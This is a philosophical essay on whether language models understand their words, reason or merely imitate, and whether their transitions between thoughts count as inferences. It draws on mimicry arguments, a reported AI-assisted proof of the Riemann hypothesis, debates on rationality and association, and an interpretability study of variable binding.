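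### Meaningful words and a speaker who understands

A departure board at a station may display the sentence "The 9:40 is ten minutes late." The sentence is meaningful and either true or false, but the board doesn't understand it. We can explain its meaning by what the system's designers intended it to convey. A chatbot's engineers don't choose its sentences in this way, but those sentences could still be meaningful even if the chatbot doesn't understand them.

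Emma Borg defended this combination in 2025, arguing that the words a language model produces can inherit their standard meanings from the linguistic community, although the model lacks the original intentionality that she thinks agency and conscious understanding require. Stone and Stojnić also separate the question of what a chatbot's sentence means from the question of whether the chatbot means anything by it. They imagine one conversation produced in three ways: by people working at enormous speed, by a simple program that stitches together passages from a store of text, and by a language model. On their account, the words have the same meanings each time. The replies of Block's lookup machine would also be meaningful, since its programmers wrote them all in English, so a system can produce meaningful English without understanding anything.

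What a person says can also differ from what she has in mind. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse that the patient there should receive her medication in two hours. He doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms, or that his watch has stopped. His instruction concerns the patient who is now in the room, although he had the other one in mind. To explain why he said it, we have to mention his beliefs about the patients and the time as well as the meanings of his words.

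We could look for a similar difference in a chatbot. Suppose it writes that the traveller's meeting is at 12:54, while an inner state records the time as 12:45. The mismatch alone would prove little, since a departure board can show a different time from the one in its database. If the recorded time also guided the chatbot's other answers, such as whether she should take a taxi from the station, that would be better evidence that it had the right time in mind. Those who think content depends on causal history would still ask how that state came to be about her meeting.

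## Imitation as a rival explanation of rational-looking talk

A system's past can matter even to someone who thinks that Swampman has thoughts, because it affects what we can infer from behaviour. A rattling noise in dry brush is a good sign of a rattlesnake, but a weaker one where harmless gopher snakes live, because they make a similar noise by shaking their tails. Similarly, sensible talk is a good sign of reasoning in people, but a system trained to reproduce that talk might do so without reasoning.

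### Signals and copies of signals

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give this suspicion a general form in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They start with monarch butterflies, which are poisonous and which birds learn to avoid. Viceroys evolved similar wings, which protect them because birds mistake them for monarchs. This explains why viceroys look as they do whether or not they are poisonous, so we can't tell from their wings whether they are. Likewise, a toy that says "hello" makes that sound because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting, so the sound doesn't show that the toy intends to greet anyone.

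Schwitzgebel and Pober treat ChatGPT as a more elaborate case of imitation. When a person tells us that the capital of California is Sacramento, her answer shows that she knows it. ChatGPT gives the same answer because pretraining reinforced outputs that matched what people who knew the capital had written. It would still say Sacramento if the capital had moved but the texts had stayed the same, and it would answer differently if the texts had said something else, even if Sacramento were still the capital.

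This contrast separates the model from us less well than it seems to. We say that people know the capital of California, though most have only read or heard it and would have repeated a wrong answer if their sources had given one. But a person who discovered a mistake in her atlas would stop repeating it, whereas pretraining rewards the model for matching the text whether the text is right or wrong.

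Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that even if a behaviour indicates some feature in the original, we can't normally infer that feature from the same behaviour in a mimic. They say that many AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness, and conclude that we can't infer consciousness from those signs in such systems. The argument also works for reasoning, but probably less well. A machine could describe a toothache by copying other descriptions, and having a toothache might not help it do so. It is harder to see how a machine could keep getting arrival times right unless something in it worked them out.

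The best-known version of the suspicion that language models only imitate rational talk dates from 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a parrot picks up sounds from its surroundings and may recombine them, so it can sound like a speaker without understanding anything it says. Millière and Buckner point out that the charge is mainly about meaning, not rote copying, so showing that language models write sentences nobody has written before does not answer it.

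Bender and colleagues argued that the appearance of understanding in fluent text is an illusion, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a stronger claim than that fluent text is poor evidence of understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street discuss the argument in *Deflating Deflationism*, where they distinguish arguments that a system's origins make mental states *superfluous* in explaining its behaviour from arguments that its origins *exclude* such states. Bender and colleagues' argument is of the second kind, so it needs a premise about what understanding requires, in this case a history of working out what other speakers mean. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that nobody knows enough about the mind to be confident of such premises. They add that post-training, which rewards answers people prefer, may well teach a model to represent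 what its readers think and want.

### How much evidence imitation removes

Bayes's rule shows what the more cautious version of the argument achieves. Let R be the claim that a system reasons and B the fact that it produces a certain transcript, such as the conversation about the train. Suppose that our credence in R is 0.5 before we see the transcript, and that a system that reasons would have a 0.9 chance of producing it. If a system that doesn't reason would have only a 0.01 chance, then

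P(R | B) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose we learn that engineers trained the system on an enormous amount of writing by rational people, and we decide that it would have had a 0.8 chance of producing the transcript even without reasoning. Then

P(R | B) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

The transcript has hardly changed our credence, but it isn't evidence against reasoning either. Even if the 0.8 rose to 0.9, our credence would only return to 0.5. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees gives us no evidence either way about whether the room is at 20 degrees.

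Schwitzgebel and Pober don't claim to have shown that AI systems lack consciousness. Likewise, the fact that a model was trained to talk rationally doesn't show that it doesn't reason. Someone who draws that conclusion needs further support, perhaps a low starting credence that the model reasons, which then needs its own defence. If we start at 0.01 because hardly any machines reason, hearing the model talk rationally leaves our credence at about 0.01 when imitation is a good rival explanation, but raises it to nearly 0.48 when it isn't.

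The figure of 0.8 may be right for a polite apology, but it is too high for the arrival time. A system that only imitated the form of answers about trains might pick any minute in the right hour, and would then be correct about one time in sixty, unless it had seen a near copy of the problem. Imitation therefore explains the wording of the model's reply much better than it explains the arrival time of 12:30.

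Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose each of ten independent transcripts had a 0.9 chance of occurring if the system were rational and a 0.8 chance if it were only imitating. Together they would multiply the odds that it is rational by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, and raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.76. Ten similar sums wouldn't raise it as much, because a system that can answer one of them from familiar patterns can probably answer the rest. Testers learn more from problems that can't all be answered from the same patterns.

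In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro imagines that we recovered one of today's language models from an alien probe. It behaves just as it does now and has the same internal representations, but we don't know how it was made. Gilestro expects that many of us would think it more likely to be intelligent than the same model from a company in California. He grants that a system's origins are evidence, but asks how much they should count once we have studied its behaviour and internal workings. They should surely count less as we learn how the network produces its replies, since we consult its training mainly to guess at that.

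### Whether imitating reasoners takes reasoning

A system might use reasoning to imitate people who reason, so imitation and reasoning need not be rival explanations. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility too. If producing a poison were the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern, butterflies that copied monarchs would be poisonous. Schwitzgebel and Pober also expect mimicry to become harder as the audience becomes more discerning, until only the real thing would satisfy an audience that noticed everything.

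Inferring that a language model can't reason because it only predicts tokens, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, ignores the possibility that predicting tokens may require reasoning. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that "predicts the next token" covers many tasks, though the phrase sounds like a single simple one. Some are tasks we would ordinarily give people to test their reasoning. One is to continue the text "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Another is to continue "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes, so it arrives at". A network that has to complete thousands of sentences like the second, with different times in each, can do so most reliably by adding.

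Learning to predict text could therefore produce reasoning, but this doesn't show that it has. Training adjusts the weights to do well on average, and a collection of shortcuts may be enough for that. The small network that learned clock arithmetic found a general method, but large models also rely on shortcuts.

Grzankowski and his co-authors set two conditions for using a system's origins to explain away a mental state. The explanation from origins must be incompatible with the mental explanation, and it must be the better of the two. They think these conditions are harder to meet than sceptics realise. A person's nerve cells explain why her arm moved towards her umbrella, but most of us still say that she reached for it because she wanted to stay dry. Sceptics who deny that a language model reasons because it is only multiplying matrices must explain why the firing of neurons doesn't also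 rule out reasoning in us.

Explaining a model's rational-looking talk only by its training to predict text tells us very little, because we could give the same explanation afterwards whatever the model said, right or wrong. By contrast, the hypothesis that the model can work out what other people believe predicts that it will succeed at other tasks that require this. The training explanation may seem simpler because it doesn't include any mental states, but simplicity should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good.

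A sceptic might answer that we can predict something from how models are trained, namely that they will fail when someone makes small changes to a familiar problem. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, which is that the model matches superficial patterns. It adds that training to predict text is compatible with both that hypothesis and a general ability. This seems right, and sceptics would have a better case if they replaced the vague claim that the model imitates with a definite one about how it produces its answers.

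Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who accepts that language models write new text but holds that they succeed by interpolation, meaning that they handle cases close enough to many training examples and can't reliably go beyond them. We can test this claim by giving models cases further from their training examples, though it is hard to say how far is far enough.

But a cautious sceptic does not have to meet both conditions. An explanation from origins has to beat the explanation that includes reasoning only if the sceptic wants to show that there is no reasoning. A transcript is already poor evidence of reasoning if training would probably have produced it without any. The four philosophers themselves make a similar point about chatbots that say they are having experiences, because their training text contains so many descriptions of experience. Whether a correct chain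 of reasoning is also poor evidence depends on how likely training was to produce that chain without reasoning.

Post-training further complicates the comparison with parrots. When it rewards only answers that a program can verify, a model can't be rewarded just for resembling human writing. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that chatbots trained this way are not pure mimics, but they think the ability to produce readable text at all still depends on mimicry from pretraining. They say their argument would not apply to models trained mainly by interacting with the world.

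Kempt and Lavie conclude that the parrot comparison suited early language models but not reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. A parrot learns nothing from what it says, whereas a reasoning model can write down a possible solution, find a mistake in it and try another. They call this simulated reasoning and argue that it is one kind of reasoning, although they deny that the models understand or know anything in the demanding sense.

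Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it reproduces. A child who copies the steps of long division and applies them to new numbers is dividing, because she has copied the procedure that gets the result. A child who holds a book and moves her lips like her father is also imitating an adult, but she hasn't copied the procedure, so she isn't reading. Kempt and Lavie's conclusion holds for a particular answer only if the steps the model writes, or other steps inside the network, produce that answer.

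### Scepticism that names no evidence

Gilestro thinks much talk of imitation isn't a hypothesis. In what he calls the mimicry trap, people start out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something they would accept as evidence of intelligence in anyone else, they call it mere imitation, and they would do the same with anything it did next.

One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose accomplished poems brought her fame on both sides of the Atlantic. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her, writing that religion had produced her "but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro emphasises that he is comparing only the form of the argument, not the moral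 situations. He finds the same form in the study of animals. In one experiment, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water by watching another bee do it. When tested, they rolled whichever ball was closest instead of simply copying what they had seen. Gilestro says sceptics have responded to findings like this by insisting that insects only follow reflexes.

Gilestro's remedy is to ask sceptics what a language model would have to do before they conceded that it wasn't just imitating. They must commit in advance to a test that someone could run and that they would also accept for people and animals. He thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi doesn't meet these conditions. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi holds that intelligence requires processing meanings, that language models process only the form of texts, and that they therefore have no intelligence, however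 they behave. Nothing a model did could count against the second premise unless Floridi said what processing meanings would look like.

Gilestro also puts the complaint in terms of probability. Suppose that "real" intelligence requires some essence E, which makes no difference to the behaviour B or to the mechanism M that researchers find inside the system. Then

P(B, M | E) = P(B, M | not E)

and no discovery of either kind could change our credence in E. This is correct, but it means only that our credence should stay where it was. Gilestro needs Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need, to go on to reject E.

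The demand for evidence is fair to anyone who offers imitation as an explanation of what models do. It is less fair to Searle, whose claim that no program is enough for understanding isn't a prediction about performance. Asking him which performance would change his mind assumes that performance is what matters, which he denies, so his critics have to attack his premises, as the Churchlands did. Gilestro's own view would fail a similar test. He adopts a working definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, and later argues that anyone who denies "real" intelligence to a system with all the functional marks of intelligence is redefining the word. But if intelligence consists of having those marks, no evidence could show that a system had them all and lacked intelligence.

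The comparison with Wheatley also leaves out the reason the imitation argument has force. The printers had no independent reason to think that she could have written such poems without a poet's abilities. We do have an independent reason to think that language models could talk rationally without being rational, because we know that engineers trained them to continue text as people would. A sceptic who relies on this avoids the trap and can accept success on problems whose solutions nobody had written down as evidence of rationality.

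Gilestro argued more strongly in an earlier version of the paper, calling it "ontological extravagance" to suppose that a system with every mark of understanding lacked something invisible. In the May 2026 version, he says people can accept that models are intelligent in his sense and remain undecided about whether the models' words have meaning, provided they say what would settle the question.

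### A proof that nobody had written

The clearest cases in which a language model had nothing to copy come from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula gives about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion numbers, and is off by only 38,262. Riemann's hypothesis limits how far off such estimates can be, however high we count. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof in November 2026 that he had found with Claude.

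The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Two independent groups announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

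The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives Claude more of the credit, reporting that Alpöge steered the work to the right setting and Claude then supplied the chain. Both articles quote Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the project took about six weeks.

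Claude could not have copied this proof, because nobody had written one. Nor could the proof have succeeded just by resembling good mathematical writing. Mimicry works on an audience that judges by appearance, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Even with a one in a million chance of error per line, we would expect about 17 wrong lines, and a single one could invalidate the proof.

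Lean rejects invalid steps, which makes it possible to build a long proof from attempts that often fail. But it doesn't check whether a valid step is useful, and most valid steps lead nowhere near the Riemann hypothesis. Something other than Lean had to choose the useful ones, which answers the sceptic who says Lean did the hard part by rejecting mistakes.

Alpöge made some of those choices, so we can't tell from the proof alone how much Claude could have done without him. An earlier result is better evidence of that. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain solutions of an equation, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6%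 to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other instances of itself vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than tell it to keep going. So Claude must have made most of the choices in that project.

The August result drew on decades of other people's research, and the November proof began with Stepanov's mathematics. Mathematicians often work this way too, taking a method from one field, finding where it breaks down in another and repairing it. A sceptic could call this interpolation between known methods, but if it counts as imitation, then imitation is one way of reasoning and not a rival explanation.

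The results therefore make it very unlikely that Claude only imitates mathematical reasoning. They are weaker evidence that a chatbot reasons when it answers a question about trains. Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used, and Claude had weeks to work and a program to check its steps. A model may also reason in mathematics but rely on familiar phrases when someone asks for advice about a difficult colleague.

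They also don't affect Searle's argument. He never denied that a machine could manipulate symbols correctly, and formal proof, more than any other activity, requires little beyond that. Nobody thinks Lean understands prime numbers, even though it checked 17 million lines.

Even a person can publish a correct proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He hopes to understand the argument and write it up properly. To find out whether Claude understands it, we could question Claude as Turing's examiner questioned the machine about its sonnet. We might ask why the chain has to be so long and which other problems the same idea might solve. Mathematicians could check the answers, and while the proof is this new, Claude could not have found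 them in a textbook.

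## Whether language models draw conclusions for reasons

A system that does more than imitate might still not draw conclusions for reasons. Suppose a traveller knows that her train arrives at 12:30 and her meeting starts at 12:45. If she compares the two times and concludes that she will be on time, she has made an inference. If the words "on time" just come to mind whenever she thinks about trains, she has only made an association, and she would have had the same thought if the meeting had been at noon. Philosophers disagree about whether language models make inferences, only associate, or have no thoughts at all.

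### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all.

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

For this argument, Gottlieb and colleagues define a thinker as rational if and only if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if and only if the thinker's premises entail or confirm the conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if they guarantee it, as the traveller's two times guarantee that she arrives before her meeting starts. They confirm it if they make it more likely, as a wet lawn makes it more likely that it rained.

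Stoljar and Zhang say that if ChatGPT could think, it would not be rational, because its premises would all be about statistical patterns among words, while its conclusions would be about the world. Philosophers call confusing a word with what it stands for a use-mention fallacy. Someone would commit it by concluding that the city of Paris has five letters because its name does. Similarly, "Paris" often occurs near "France", but that is a fact about two words, and on Stoljar and Zhang's view such facts don't support conclusions about where a city is.

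But patterns among words can be excellent evidence about the world. If thousands of people independently write that Paris is in France, it very probably is. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that this is good evidence only for someone who believes the writers knew where Paris was. ChatGPT would lack that belief if all its premises were about words.

It is less clear why ChatGPT's premises should all be about words. Only light reaches the traveller's eyes from a departure board, but her premises are about trains. Similarly, a model that receives only text could have premises about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training a model to predict words selects for the ability to track features of the world, because representing the world is an efficient way to predict what people write about it. Whether Stoljar and Zhang are right about ChatGPT's premises therefore depends on what gives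 inner states their content. Mollo and Millière, for example, hold that post-training can give a model states that represent the world.

Stoljar and Zhang also consider whether ChatGPT's conclusions might be about words too. They allow that its inferences could then be correct, though only as inferences about tokens. But if most of ChatGPT's inferences about tokens were correct, it would be rational by their definition. Their argument then wouldn't show that ChatGPT doesn't think, only that it doesn't think about Paris.

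### Whether a thinker could always be wrong

Stoljar and Zhang accept that people reason badly in many experiments, and they don't say that thinkers are rational by definition. But they ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say we would do better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. Davidson made rationality a condition of thought for similar reasons.

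This example supports too little for Stoljar and Zhang's argument. If nothing that is always wrong can think, then every thinker is sometimes right, but it doesn't follow that most of its inferences are correct. Stoljar and Zhang could repair the argument by replacing "is rational" with "sometimes responds correctly to its evidence" in both premises. The repaired argument would still reach their conclusion if ChatGPT's premises were all about words and never supported its conclusions about the world, because ChatGPT would then never respond correctly.

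Gottlieb and colleagues reply with an argument of their own.

1. Anything that is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. Anything that is making incorrect inferences is making inferences.
3. Anything that is making inferences is thinking.
4. Therefore, anything that is being irrational is thinking.

Stoljar and Zhang accept that irrationality is making incorrect inferences and that inferring is thinking, so Gottlieb and colleagues focus on showing that incorrect inferences are inferences. They point out that "incorrect inference" is unlike "kosher bacon", which isn't bacon. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Similarly, someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.

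All of this seems right, but Stoljar and Zhang can accept it. A game of chess with one illegal move is still a game of chess, but it doesn't follow that people could play chess using only illegal moves. Similarly, even if every irrational creature thinks, there may be no creature that is always irrational. To refute Stoljar and Zhang, Gottlieb and colleagues would need an example of a thinker that is never right.

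Stoljar and Zhang come closest when they mention that a mind could have a bad rule of inference built in, such as affirming the consequent, which takes us from "if F, then G" and "G" to "F". A creature with only this rule would never make a valid inference. But they also count an inference as correct if the premises merely confirm the conclusion. Someone might reason that if it rained, the lawn is wet, and the lawn is wet, so it rained. This is often good reasoning, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues explain in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). They use the wet lawn to illustrate abduction, or inferring a likely cause from an effect, and note that the inference would be a fallacy if treated as a deduction.

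The creature would therefore often be right by Stoljar and Zhang's standard. A thinker that is never right is harder to describe than it seems, so the reply does not refute the repaired premise. The remaining doubt about the argument from rationality is whether a language model's premises would all be about words.

### Thinking by association alone

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, their thoughts probably follow one another only by association, as when thinking of Paris makes you think of France. Such a model would be an arational thinker rather than an irrational one.

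They start from the fact that giving someone a reason doesn't remove an association. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomit. The smell may make you feel sick afterward, even if you learn that somebody had poisoned your meal and that lutefisk is normally harmless. Repeatedly smelling lutefisk without being sick could weaken the association. Psychologists call this extinction. It also happens when a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell keeps hearing the bell without getting food. Another method, counterconditioning, gives something a new positive or negative value, as when an owner fits her dog with a collar that shocks it whenever it tries to leave the yard.

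Inferences, by contrast, respond to reasons. Someone who infers from her wet lawn that it rained will give up this conclusion if she learns that a neighbour left a sprinkler on. Gottlieb and colleagues base the following argument on this difference.

1. If we can directly change a transition between thoughts only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, the transition is probably associative.
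2. We can directly change a language model's transitions only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons.
3. Therefore, a language model's transitions are probably associative.

They defend the claim about language models by considering four ways to change what a model does: more pretraining, fine-tuning, changing its settings and chatting with it.

To illustrate further pretraining, Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It will always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely comes after "sleep", it will eventually write "peacefully" instead. They call this a clear case of extinction.

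A model that learned from internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". If human raters give such replies low scores during fine-tuning, a form of post-training, the model becomes less likely to produce them. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a model's behaviour as shocks discourage a dog's.

A user can also change a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is might say "France, which is in Europe" at a higher temperature. Changing the temperature neither conditions the model nor gives it a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues say it doesn't change the transition directly. They compare it to electrodes in your brain that make you think of food whenever you try to do a sum. The electrodes would disrupt your thinking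 whether you normally did sums by inference or by association, so we couldn't learn from their effect which one you used.

The comparison with electrodes is fair, but the comparison between training and conditioning is weaker. Conditioning is a good comparison for "sleep furiously", because extinction weakens a link between two particular things. But training gave the clock-arithmetic network a general method that also worked for new sums. A teacher who marks sums right or wrong until her pupils stop making mistakes also uses reward and correction, and her pupils may learn a method too. So the way we change a transition is poor evidence of what kind of transition we produce.

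Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the teacher can also explain a mistake, and the pupil will stop making it because she sees the reason. Their argument then depends on whether explaining a mistake to a language model can have a similar effect.

### Changing a model's mind by talking to it

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that chatting is the hardest of the four cases for them. We can give a model what look like reasons and watch it respond appropriately. It can also pick up a new pattern from a prompt. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, it may answer that 4 goes with 9, as if it had worked out that y = 2x + 1. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but deny that it is evidence of inference.

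Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a language model can't infer anything from what a user writes, mainly because its weights don't change during a conversation. To infer something is to respond to a reason that actually moves you, which philosophers call a motivating reason. Vegetables are good for you, but that isn't your reason for eating them if you only want to please your parents. Some philosophers say that a motivating reason is a belief, others that it is the proposition believed, and still others that it is a fact. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that on all these views, nothing can be your reason unless you believe it. If a language model has beliefs, they say, it stores them in its weights. Since the weights stay fixed, they conclude that the model can't come to believe what the user writes or have it as a reason for anything.

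Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that a user's message might give a language model a reason by changing what the model attends to. Attention in these models is a mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. But attention isn't always rational or irrational, and it is neither when a gunshot makes you turn your head. According to the philosopher Susanna Siegel, attention can be rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when someone reads job applications selectively because of a conclusion she has drawn from a prejudice. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that we would have to know whether the model makes inferences before we could tell whether its attention can be judged this way.

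In the train conversation, the model withdrew its warning after the traveller wrote that her meeting had moved to 12:45. If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, the new time can't have been the model's reason for this, because her message didn't change its weights.

This argument overstates the importance of permanent storage. Some people with brain injuries can't form lasting memories but can still follow a conversation. If we told one of them that a meeting had moved to 12:45, she could conclude that the traveller would be on time. The new time would be her reason, even if she forgot it ten minutes later. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves say that thoughts include momentary judgements as well as standing beliefs. A model's temporary activity might contain a judgement that the meeting is at 12:45, even though its weights are fixed.

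It also matters whether we mean the model or one of its running instances, although Gottlieb and colleagues hope that nothing depends on this. The traveller's message changes the instance she is talking to, because it becomes part of the text that the instance processes for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model. If the instance is what thinks, it can change its mind while the weights stay the same, just as a person can change her mind while most of her brain stays the same.

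A model's fixed weights are no evidence that it can't revise a conclusion, since people usually revise conclusions without changing how they reason. A friend who hears the new meeting time from the traveller no longer thinks the meeting is at 12:15, but she would still conclude that someone who arrives at 12:30 for a 12:15 meeting is late. A sceptic could say that the model hasn't revised anything, because the same network has merely received a new input and produced a new output. That description is true, but it also fits the friend.

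Whether a model revises its answer rationally or merely reacts to a prompt must depend on how the message leads to the new answer. Suppose the model had only learned to write "on time" when "meeting" and "12:45" occurred close together. It would also have written "on time" if the traveller had said "My colleague's meeting has moved to 12:45" or "The meeting hasn't moved to 12:45 after all." Neither message gives it a reason to withdraw its warning, though both contain nearly the same words as the original. A model that responds to reasons would keep the warning in both cases. When the traveller's own meeting had moved, it would withdraw the warning and also stop suggesting that she tell her colleagues she will be late, even if she hadn't asked about that again.

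Feeling sick at the smell of lutefisk doesn't respond to information in this way. So if a model passed a wide range of such tests, Gottlieb and colleagues would have to explain why its transitions should be classed with that feeling. Whether the transitions would count as inferences depends on what an inference is.

### Three accounts of inference

The most demanding account that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss is the philosopher Paul Boghossian's. He proposed in 2014 that someone makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) develops this into what he calls an agential account, on which inferring is something a person does. This is why we can hold people responsible for reasoning badly.

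Boghossian also distinguishes an inference from an argument. A chatbot's reply may contain a good argument, but so may a page from a printer, and neither text shows that anything took the premises to support the conclusion. He denies that taking premises to support a conclusion requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, so a model wouldn't be ruled out just because it couldn't reflect on itself. But it would need beliefs and some appreciation of how one belief supports another. Millière and Buckner judge that, on accounts of this kind, the case for saying that language models reason is "somewhat tenuous".

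It is hard to say what taking is. If it were a further belief that the two times support the conclusion, the traveller would also have to get from that belief to the conclusion, which looks like another inference and so would require another act of taking. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, suggests that our sense that a conclusion follows comes from a feeling rather than a belief. Such feelings are a way of monitoring our own thinking. If Shea is right, we would have to find out whether a language model has anything that monitors its steps in a similar way.

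Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that the core of inference is simpler. They define a bare inferential transition as a move between mental representations that have parts arranged as in a sentence. The move has to happen because a rule built into the system applies to that structure, with nothing else intervening. One such rule is

F(X); if F(X), then G(X); therefore G(X)

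A built-in rule of inference applies to thoughts about a black chair and a brown couch alike, because it depends only on how the representations are put together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that following such a rule is already an implicit way of taking the premises to support the conclusion. People also make inferences that they are disposed to endorse, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call rich inferential transitions.

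A language model's right and wrong answers can't settle whether it makes bare inferential transitions. A system can often break a rule that is built into it, since for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum it is enough that the rule would describe the system's transitions if nothing interfered with them. A system can also behave as a rule requires without having the rule. We therefore have to look at how the model represents things. Gottlieb and colleagues mention evidence from 2023 that transformers, the type of network used for language models, don't bind variables. Binding a variable means linking a symbol to whatever it stands for on a given occasion, as X must stand for the same chair throughout the rule above. If transformers couldn't do this, they couldn't make inferences of this kind.

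Cameron Buckner, who wrote the survey with Millière, designed the most permissive of the three accounts to include animals and infants, who have no language. His example is a group of lions that have learned to hunt giraffes in sandy riverbeds. A giraffe's kick normally makes it too dangerous to hunt, but a giraffe stuck in the sand can't kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe in a riverbed, she judges that the situation is like others in which hunting was safe. Buckner counts this as an inference, although it depends on similarity rather than a logical rule. Gottlieb and colleagues add that it would still be an inference if the sand turned out too thin to trap the giraffe and the lioness got kicked.

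Millière and Buckner say that a language model would reason in this minimal sense if its steps followed general procedures that respond to structure, and didn't just activate memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. The network that learned clock arithmetic seems to meet this condition, and large models probably do on at least some tasks.

Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. On his view, language models could make inferences even if Gottlieb and colleagues are correct that the models only associate. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line may not be sharp, but they still treat the two as alternatives. Language models' success in mathematics is a reason to side with Buckner. Millière and Buckner report that models are increasingly good at competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. If association can find the steps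 of such proofs, calling a model's thinking associative tells us little about what it can't do.

### Looking for logical steps inside the network

Shea's distinction between two kinds of step helps to compare these accounts with evidence from inside networks. According to Millière and Buckner, he calls a step content-specific if it works only because of what it is about, as when a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". By contrast, the rule that leads from "F" and "if F, then G" to "G" works the same way whatever F and G are about. Floridi and colleagues say that language models lack explicit logical rules and generate text from learned associations. They also call the process stochastic, but this can't be what rules out inference, since they accept that other probabilistic programs can in effect infer the best explanation of a patient's symptoms. Researchers can test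 the claim about rules by studying networks as they solve logical problems.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to find the value of a variable in a short computer program. If a program contained the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and ended with a query for w, the network had to trace w back to j, j to k, and k to 2. Each program had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other assignments included as distractions.

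At first, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, where the answer to a long chain often appeared, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Later in training, its accuracy jumped again, eventually passing 99.9% on programs it had never seen.

To find out how it did this, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a program and on a copy that had a different number at the start of the chain. They then transferred parts of the network's activity from the copy's run into the original's. If the network then gave the new number, those parts had been carrying the value. The value usually moved along the chain one assignment at a time as the network processed the program. Separate parts of the activity encoded numbers and variable names, and exchanging only those parts between two programs changed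 the network's answer as expected in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

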